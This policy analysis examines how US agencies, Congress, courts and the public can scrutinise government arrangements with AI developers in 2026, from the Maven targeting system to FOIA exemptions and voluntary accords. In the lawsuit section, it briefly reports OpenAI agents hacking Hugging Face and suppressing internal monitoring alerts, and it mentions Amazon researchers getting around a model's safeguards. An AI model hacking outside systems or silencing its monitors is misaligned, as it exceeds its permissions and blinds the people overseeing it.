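Even a well-written limit is of little use if nobody outside the department can check whether the military keeps to it. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017. The targeting system, now supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to suggest what to strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined the system's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Reported harm increased, although this doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

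On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the war.

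Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gives the fullest account of the strike's cause. The officials blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, while Trump publicly blamed Iran. In July, Mabourakh (2026) complained in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* that the Pentagon had finished its investigation without releasing it, and the findings were still unpublished in late November.

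The deaths are well established, and there is strong evidence that American missiles caused them. AI's role is much less certain. Anonymous officials described an unpublished review to reporters, and they may have had reasons to blame the software, their colleagues or the staff cuts. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir had said there was no evidence its software was at fault. That denial is hard to assess while the government withholds the evidence, but it could be true in a narrow sense. If someone had given Maven an old record that listed the school as a military building, the software might have worked as designed.

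It is also unclear how carefully anyone checked the target. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab, but he was not reporting a finding. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although this is not the time spent on each target, because teams work in parallel and planners choose many targets in advance. "A human in the loop" can mean someone who approves a target after a few seconds' glance or someone who spends an hour checking recent images.

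Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike, during the phase-out period that Trump had ordered the day before. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The second statement is credible because Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts and has no direct view of how the department uses the model. For the same reason, Amodei could vouch for the military's stated policy but not for what happened in Minab.

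His answer also shows that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the ban on autonomous warfare it fought to keep in its policy, and no reliable way to learn of a breach. The strike may not have breached the ban anyway. If an officer approved the target, the attack was not autonomous in the usual sense, and Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed the same use of Claude as OpenAI's terms would.

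Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that Claude identified the school, ranked it as a target or processed information about it. The system's logs might answer the question if they recorded which model handled the target and what the reviewing officer saw, but the Pentagon has not released any such records.

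## What can legislators, courts and the public find out?

Someone who wanted the Maven records from Minab, or the text of a testing agreement, could ask the agency, persuade a committee of Congress to demand them, look for them in a lawsuit or hope that an insider talks. Asking agencies has produced very little so far. Most of what outsiders know about these arrangements came from court cases, leaks and the companies' own publications. Congress has the strongest legal claim to the rest, but it can press that claim only when the majority party wants to. Members who see classified material usually can't repeat it.

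### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days and release everything that doesn't fall under one of nine exemptions. The act doesn't cover companies' own files or the White House staff whose only job is to advise the president.

Public records requests are nearly useless for checking whether a company kept a pledge, because the pledge's text is already public and the evidence is in the company's files. Auditors under the 2026 accord will report to company boards, so nobody can request their findings unless a company gives the government a copy. The National Archives holds the Biden White House's records of the 2023 negotiations, but the public can't request them until January 2030.

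Testing agreements and defence contracts are better targets because agencies hold signed copies, but several exemptions can block their release. Exemption 1 covers properly classified material. A judge can read the documents in private and overrule the classification, though judges rarely do. Exemption 3 covers anything that another statute keeps secret. For instance, a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities, classified or not, so its hacking benchmark is among the hardest federal records to obtain.

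Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential business information, matters most for ordinary testing agreements. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps. The lower courts ordered disclosure because they saw no proof that it would cause the shops "substantial competitive harm", a test dating from 1974. When the department gave up, a grocers' trade association took over the case and won. Justice Neil Gorsuch found no such test in the statute. He wrote in the majority opinion, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (Gorsuch, 2019), that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader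 Media*. The three justices in the minority would still have required the government to show some harm.

The ruling probably changed less for AI developers than for companies in most other industries. Since 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, had applied an easier test to information that companies supply voluntarily. It adopted that test in a case about safety reports that the nuclear industry shared with its regulator. Developers take part in CAISI's tests by choice, so most of what they hand over would have qualified under that test before 2019 too.

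Officials can do much to create this exemption by promising secrecy when they sign an agreement. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says an assurance of secrecy can be express or implied by how an agency has treated similar information. It also says a company loses the protection if the agency told it beforehand that the information would become public. If CAISI announced in advance that it would publish summary scores, a developer that still took part would therefore have little ground to object under Exemption 4.

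One of the two decent arguments a requester has left is that the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person", and government testers produced their scores themselves. This argument has limits. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a passengers' group asked for the papers behind the aviation regulator's decision to let the aircraft fly again. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the regulator withhold them, including some of its own comments that would have revealed Boeing's information.

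The other argument rests on a 2016 amendment that lets an agency use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. The Supreme Court didn't apply the amendment because the *Argus Leader* had made its request earlier. An appeals court in New York has since read the amendment to require harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the test that Gorsuch rejected.

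### What one request produced

In August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four offices for records on the early-access framework, including any on its legal basis. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director replied within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite the request, and it said it would take longer because of "limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Protect Democracy then sued, and the two sides agreed in September on producing documents, The Information reported. On 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

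The refusal was still informative because it came with an index describing each withheld record. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, the first dated 25 June, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. So officials were approving customers more than a month before they finished the rules. They also treated at least one model as covered, although they have never publicly named one. The only record the government cites on legal authority is a draft executive order from May. Either officials wrote no separate justification, or they wrote one that their search missed.

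The government claims that the framework is classified, although a White House official had implied in August that it wasn't, and officials had already gone through it with companies. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under special procedures. The government also cites the president's right to confidential advice. In 2013 a judge in Washington objected to government by "secret law" and rejected a similar claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. That directive was unclassified, so classification is probably the government's strongest ground here. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the government's grounds by 6 November.

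Even when a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request succeeds, the records usually arrive late. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the latest fiscal year with available figures, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process simple ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A leading developer may release several models in that time.

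### The extra shield for defence agreements

Companies that seek other transaction agreements with the Pentagon get additional protection from disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Defense Department may withhold for five years the proposals, confidential business plans and confidential technical information that a company submits when seeking a research award. Prototype awards like OpenAI's fall under a neighbouring section that relies on the same authority, so the protection probably covers them too. If it does, the department may withhold what OpenAI submitted for its June 2025 award until about mid-2030.

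The protection from disclosure covers only what the company submitted, so a requester could still ask for the signed agreement, including any clause on surveillance or weapons. Courts have disagreed about whether negotiated terms count as information "obtained from" a company. The price is harder to withhold, because the Justice Department accepts that a claim to confidentiality is often weaker when it concerns what the government pays.

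Until 2014, the department had to send Congress an annual report on research agreements of this kind, explaining why it had not used an ordinary contract or grant. Congress then gave up this source of information. It has since told the department to keep track of which organisations do the work, which is useful but does not cover the agreements' terms.

Records of how the military uses AI are even harder to get. The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation, is suing the Department of Defense for refusing to disclose how senior officials use generative AI, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

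### Why the open-meeting law rarely applies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires public notice, open meetings and minutes when officials set up a group of outsiders to advise them. It probably doesn't cover the White House meeting of 4 August, where companies reviewed the framework, because it applies to groups that give advice collectively, and officials can say that they asked each company for its own view. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the Washington appeals court also ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Trump's AI task force seems safely outside the act if only officials belong to it.

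The Federal Advisory Committee Act does apply to formal bodies. In 2020 a judge ruled that it covered the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, so the commission had to open its meetings. But the government negotiates pledges, testing agreements and defence contracts directly with companies, so there is usually no committee whose meetings the public could attend.

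### What Congress can demand

The text of FOIA provides that its exemptions don't apply to Congress. In practice, the executive branch extends this right only to committees acting through their chairs, who belong to the majority party. An ordinary member may get no more than a constituent would. An old statute lets any seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from an agency, but the courts have never finally settled whether members can enforce it.

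A hearing is the easiest tool to use and probably the best one for checking a pledge. A senator can ask a chief executive in public whether the company has hired its auditor and what the auditor saw, and a knowingly false answer is a crime. For more detail, a committee can issue a subpoena. Subpoenaing a developer is simpler than subpoenaing an agency, because a company can't claim executive privilege or use a nondisclosure agreement as a defence. A committee that wanted CAISI's findings on a model could demand the developer's copy, at least if the findings were unclassified.

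When an official defies a subpoena, Congress has to either file a civil suit, which is slow, or ask the Justice Department to prosecute a fellow executive branch official. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021.

Spending bills and expiring laws give members more leverage. Congress can attach a condition to an agency's money, such as a report on every testing agreement within 60 days. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies find and fix software flaws, depends on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Protect Democracy's memorandum describes a contested series of short extensions. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, was holding out for unrelated changes. He or a successor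 could as easily demand the clearinghouse's unpublished terms of participation. The act is also one of the government's grounds for withholding the early-access framework, and Congress could remove that ground by amending the act.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can examine their records and normally publishes what it finds. It can also examine companies' records under many defence AI deals, because prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must generally allow this, with an exception for some firms that are new to government audits. GAO reports often take a year or more. Its access to intelligence agencies has long been disputed, so it could tell Congress more about the Pentagon's AI contracts than about the NSA's benchmark.

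The intelligence committees fill part of that gap, because the law requires spy agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. That seems to include the NSA's work on AI models. Different committees oversee CAISI, and still others oversee the Pentagon's contracts, so few members see more than one part of the government's dealings with a developer. Notices to committees can also omit information the law requires, as Hegseth's letters about Anthropic did.

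### Why briefed members stay quiet

A member of Congress who learns something classified can't lawfully repeat it to constituents, the press or colleagues who aren't authorized to hear it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But their own chamber can punish them, and the agencies may tell them less afterwards. Both intelligence committees have a procedure for releasing secrets over a president's objection, though it requires a vote of the full chamber and has had little effect in practice.

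In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. If a member of an intelligence committee thought today that the NSA had set its AI threshold badly, their public warning might be just as vague.

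Legislators can speak more freely about material that is confidential but unclassified. A senator who had read an unclassified framework could describe it. Officials can discourage this by showing the text in a reading room and keeping the only copy.

### How Britain compares

British information law is somewhat more favourable to requesters than American law. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. To withhold commercially sensitive information, officials must also show that the public interest favours secrecy, which America's Exemption 4 does not require. A separate exemption gives stronger protection to information that a company supplied in confidence, but it generally doesn't cover a contract both sides negotiated. An independent commissioner can order release without a lawsuit. But anything that came from or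 relates to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, is absolutely exempt, which could matter a good deal for tests of AI models' hacking ability.

Parliament has less power than Congress to find out about these agreements. A select committee can call for witnesses and documents, but it has no practical way to punish a minister who refuses, and civil servants give evidence on their minister's behalf. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material about the spy agencies, but the prime minister nominates its members and can have passages removed from its reports. The committee's founding statute does not name the AI Security Institute.

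### What lawsuits bring out

Lawsuits have so far revealed more than information requests, mostly by accident. Someone who sues in federal court must show standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer could not sue to see the CIA's accounts, because he was no worse off than anybody else. A citizen who objected to a secret AI contract would have the same problem. Anthropic had standing because Hegseth's designation cost it business, and its lawsuit made its emails with the Pentagon public. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had quietly agreed on a surveillance clause, nobody outside would have had standing to sue.

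A state attorney general can get information from developers more easily. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Fifteen states also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Companies' answers to such demands normally stay confidential unless the state goes to court.

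Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he alleges the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. New information would come from discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In principle, these could include reports that CAISI sent to OpenAI.

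Four nonprofits have sued five developers to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, *Claims Journal* reported. The main such law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which is an obstacle for a campaign group. If the nonprofits overcome it, they could seek documents from all five companies.

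Neither suit is yet known to have made a confidential government test public. Judges routinely let companies keep trade secrets sealed during discovery, and a settlement can end a case before anyone outside sees the evidence. Evidence is harder to keep private once a case goes to trial. During Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, a coalition of more than 50 groups wrote that the trial was revealing new evidence about OpenAI's governance, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition was already critical of OpenAI, but the trial gave it testimony to cite when it asked Bonta to reopen his earlier deal with the company.

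Government secrets are better protected than company secrets. A state court generally can't force a federal agency to hand over records. In any court, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps out evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security and sometimes ends the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said the report contained secrets about the plane's equipment, and the Court did not read it. The report, which became public about half a century later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and little that looked secret.

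### Whistleblowers

An insider may be the only person who can show that a company broke a pledge. American law protects some insiders much better than others. A CAISI scientist who reports a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" is protected in principle, even when reporting it to a journalist. But this protection doesn't cover classified information or disclosures that a statute specifically forbids, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential information without authority. Going to an inspector general or to Congress is safer.

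NSA employees have to use a narrower channel. They take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who passes it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld such a complaint, about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, from Congress for weeks.

Whistleblower protection for developers' staff comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention disclosures to reporters. Contracts can also discourage staff from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable equity. The company dropped the practice after a journalist exposed it.

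### A hypothetical test result

The following case is invented. On 1 March, CAISI's testers find that an unreleased model can give useful help with making a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards switched on. The developer plans to release the model on 11 March. The developer adds a filter that stops most of the testers' attacks, then releases the model on schedule, before the testers can test the filter properly. The model is poor at hacking, so the June 2026 order doesn't cover it, and none of the findings are classified.

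On release day, the developer's safety staff, some of its managers and CAISI's testers know about the hazard. Specialists at other agencies probably know too, since NIST (2026) says evaluators from across government may take part. The table shows what each group could then do.

| Who | Know on 11 March? | Whom may they tell? | What can they compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Anyone, unless its agreement with CAISI limits this | Nothing from CAISI |
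| CAISI and other agencies' staff | Yes | Other officials and Congress; the public only with authority | Nothing under the testing agreement |
| The developer's independent directors | Only if managers or auditors tell them | Each other and the auditor | The company's own records |
| Committees of Congress | Only if someone tells them | The public | Records from both sides, by subpoena |
| California's attorney general | Probably not | The public, in a lawsuit | The company's records, but not CAISI's |
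| The European Commission | Perhaps, if the model is on sale in Europe | Other regulators, in confidence | Documents from the developer |
| Researchers, customers and the public | No | Anyone | Agency records under FOIA, subject to exemptions |

The earliest honest answer would come from the developer on 11 March. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The developer writes the report itself and may remove trade secrets or details whose publication would threaten public safety. It could truthfully write that government testers had found weaknesses and that it had strengthened its safeguards, without disclosing that nobody had checked the new filter.

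Outside researchers might find the same weakness within days or weeks, without learning that the government already knew. A leak could come at any time. A committee that heard about the test could hold a hearing within a few months if its chair was willing. A journalist who filed a FOIA request on 12 March would be due an answer in early April, but would more likely be refused under Exemption 4 in autumn. A lawsuit over the refusal would then take a year or more. The journalist would also have to know that the test existed, and CAISI doesn't publish a list of its tests.

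## How voluntary are the arrangements, and who has the upper hand?

None of these arrangements legally forces a developer to take part, but a company may agree because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. One explanation is pressure, in which officials use contracts, export permissions, investigations and public threats to get terms that no statute lets them impose. The opposite explanation is capture, in which companies write terms they can easily live with and get official approval in return. Pressure explains the requests to hold back models in June 2026 fairly well, while capture better explains the 2026 accord, which the head of Meta drafted.

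### Regulation by deal

The US government also bargained with companies one at a time during the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulation by Deal* (2009), by the law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, argues that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve behaved like dealmakers, using these transactions to work around the limits of their legal powers. In September 2008, for instance, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion in exchange for almost 80% of the company.

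Agencies can use deals to get around legal limits mainly because the company consents. A company that has signed rarely sues, so judges rarely decide whether the officials had the authority to make the deal. Officials also don't have to publish a draft or take comments, and they can offer one firm terms that they refuse another.

An agreement with the government can be barely voluntary. On 13 October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks and asked them to accept $125 billion of public money between them. Some didn't want it, but all nine signed that day. Paulson's talking points, which a campaign group later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, included a warning to any reluctant bank that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance".

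A government that regulates by deal may get more than the law allows, but it may also get less than it could have negotiated. In November 2008, the New York Fed settled AIG's contracts with banks at close to full value, and a government inspector later criticised it for not using its leverage to get a discount.

The bank rescue had one advantage over the AI arrangements. Congress had voted for the money ten days before Paulson's meeting.

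### A share of Nvidia's revenue

The Trump administration made a similar bargain over AI chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for licences. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down.

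The legal basis was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. But Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell chips, so they had little reason to sue, and hardly anyone else would have had standing. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation requiring the payment. In December Trump announced a 25% share for a more powerful chip, the H200. A month later the administration turned that share into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which at least rests on a trade statute.

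It is hard to say who won. The government got a share of revenue that no law entitled it to, and in exchange officials lifted a national security restriction on Nvidia. This suggests either that the restriction was never very important or that officials should have kept it.

### When does a request become a threat?

American courts have a test for separating persuasion from coercion, although they developed it for speech. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission couldn't ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), observing that people "do not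 lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, had offered to overlook violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. An official may urge companies to drop a group but may not use regulatory power to force them. Courts tell the difference by considering the official's tone and power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Winning doesn't guarantee compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages.

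These cases may not protect an AI developer. They concern officials who try to suppress speech, and courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is speech. Publishing a model's weights is probably closer to speech than selling access is, because some appeals courts treated published source code as speech in disputes over encryption around 2000. Even if publishing weights counts as speech, a judge might accept a short delay as a safety measure. Anthropic's First Amendment win against the Pentagon doesn't settle whether releasing a model is speech, because the company won on the ground that officials had punished it for criticising them.

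Customers who want a delayed model would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not sue over official pressure on the platforms because they hadn't shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own judgement, had caused their injuries.

### What officials asked developers to do

In 2026, officials made at least four documented requests about who should have a particular model:

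| When | What officials wanted | How the developer responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for federal agencies | Anthropic negotiated | The National Security Agency reportedly began using it |
| April | No access to Mythos for about 70 more companies | Anthropic kept talking | More than 150 organisations had access by June |
| 12 June | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic refused | Export controls the same day, lifted on 30 June |
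| Late June | A limited launch for GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agreed but objected | About 20 approved organisations got it first |

In April, officials negotiated to use Anthropic's Mythos model across the government, only weeks after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Officials badly wanted the model, which gave Anthropic leverage too. But they then opposed giving Mythos to more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. The government hoped to use the model itself, so it may have been protecting its own access. It is unclear whether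 officials had dropped their objection when Anthropic widened access in June.

The Fable case is the best evidence of pressure. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and nobody objected. Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got around the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it also builds competing models. At least five other companies called officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative, though Fortune (2026) cites a report that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

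On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. The letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and users had lost access by 10 p.m.

The controls formally restricted only foreigners, but American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A power over exports thus worked as a power to take a product off the domestic market, which Congress has never granted for AI models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind. The 2018 act also exempts such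 decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic had few good ways to challenge the letter in court.

Officials may have had good reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with those findings. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

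The Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Officials had imposed the controls on Anthropic alone and without notice, and no general rule required the commitments they accepted in return for lifting them. The method resembles the one Davidoff and Zaring described.

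The takedown also affected companies that received no letter. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios. An administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing.

Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office is a regulator, but Gizmodo reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, advised Altman against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off.

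Under the Supreme Court's test, this would be a close case. No one has reported an explicit threat, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable takedown. But Lutnick had power over OpenAI and had just used it on the company's main rival. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". That sounds more like a judgement about officials than agreement with them, especially as OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below its "critical" level for hacking.

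### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

An investigation can put pressure on a company even if the investigators don't intend it. In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), it then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

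These demands have a much firmer legal basis than a phone call from the White House. Congress gave the commission power over unfair or deceptive practices in 1938. A company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it may be deceiving its customers, so the commission could enforce some voluntary commitments.

Officials could choose to investigate only companies that annoy them. Congress designed the commission to be independent, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. No public evidence links the inquiry to the accord or to a request about a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the accord before the commission confirmed its subpoenas, so signing evidently didn't protect them from the inquiry.

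### Who wrote the 2026 accord?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did most of the work on Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before the signing. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Johnson therefore knew about the idea from the start, although the House never voted on the pledge.

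Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft around before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. Huang gathered support among the guests. Five people confirmed Zuckerberg's leading role to *Politico*, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Nobody has published the draft, so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for penalties or deadlines and then dropped them.

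The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to suit themselves. A one-page accord without penalties, drafted by the head of a company it covers, fits his theory fairly well. There is also an innocent reason to involve people who run AI companies, since they know which controls are practical. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

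The signatories gained official approval soon after a run of safety failures, on terms that Basu summarised as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". It is less clear that signing gained them access, because the government seems to listen to large companies whether or not they sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft had been at the August meeting on the testing framework, and Amazon's warning had helped get another company's model taken off the market.

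The government's position has since improved somewhat. In December its task force got the signatories to accept deadlines that the accord lacked. A vague promise is easy to make, but officials can later use it to seek more specific commitments.

### Smaller developers

Small companies have some access to the process. Reflection AI, a start-up, attended a White House briefing on the planned order in May alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The accord puts no duties on companies that didn't sign it, and few small developers are likely to build a model that crosses the NSA's threshold.

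The costs may reach small developers indirectly. If banks and hospitals come to expect an outside audit or a government test, a small developer will have to pay for one or lose the sale. An auditor or a secure room for testers costs a company of 100 people much more per employee than it costs Google. A month's delay is also harder on a start-up that is running out of money than on a large company.

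Companies that build on other developers' models can also lose out. A small security firm without early access to GPT-5.6 had to compete with any rivals that had it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that the firm couldn't identify those rivals because OpenAI didn't name the approved organisations.

Official pressure may be more dangerous to small developers than rules that large companies wrote. When Anthropic's best models were suspended for 18 days, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, asked officials to relent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. A start-up in the same position would have fewer supporters and might not survive a suspension that long.

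### What evidence would settle the question?

Companies appear to have done well in negotiating the June 2026 order. Its 30-day access period was much closer to what some in the industry had asked for than to the 90 days in the May draft, though officials may have started with a high number because they expected to be bargained down. The May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, Gizmodo reported, so companies didn't have to win that clause in the last weeks. They may not have trusted it much, since one objection to the May draft, according to Fortune (2026), was that a later administration could easily make the voluntary procedure mandatory. After the signing, Google's head of public affairs called the order an "important step forward", CGTN (2026) reported.

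When Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, and again when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, officials acted against it within about a day. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord and are not known to have been penalized. The simplest explanation is that officials cared much more about dangerous models and military contracts than about who signed the accord. But both punishments fell on Anthropic, which the administration already disliked, so another developer might have refused without being punished.

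The lack of other punishments doesn't prove that companies are free to refuse, because an effective threat never has to be carried out. Internal records are better evidence. Altman wrote to employees that limited release was "not our preferred long term model", which shows that he was reluctant but not that he was afraid. The 28 messages about trusted partners that the White House is withholding from Protect Democracy could show whether officials simply agreed to the customers that companies proposed or struck some off the lists. If they simply agreed, the companies kept most of the control. If they removed names, they were running a licensing system that no law had established.

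## Do the arrangements delay legislation or prepare the way for it?

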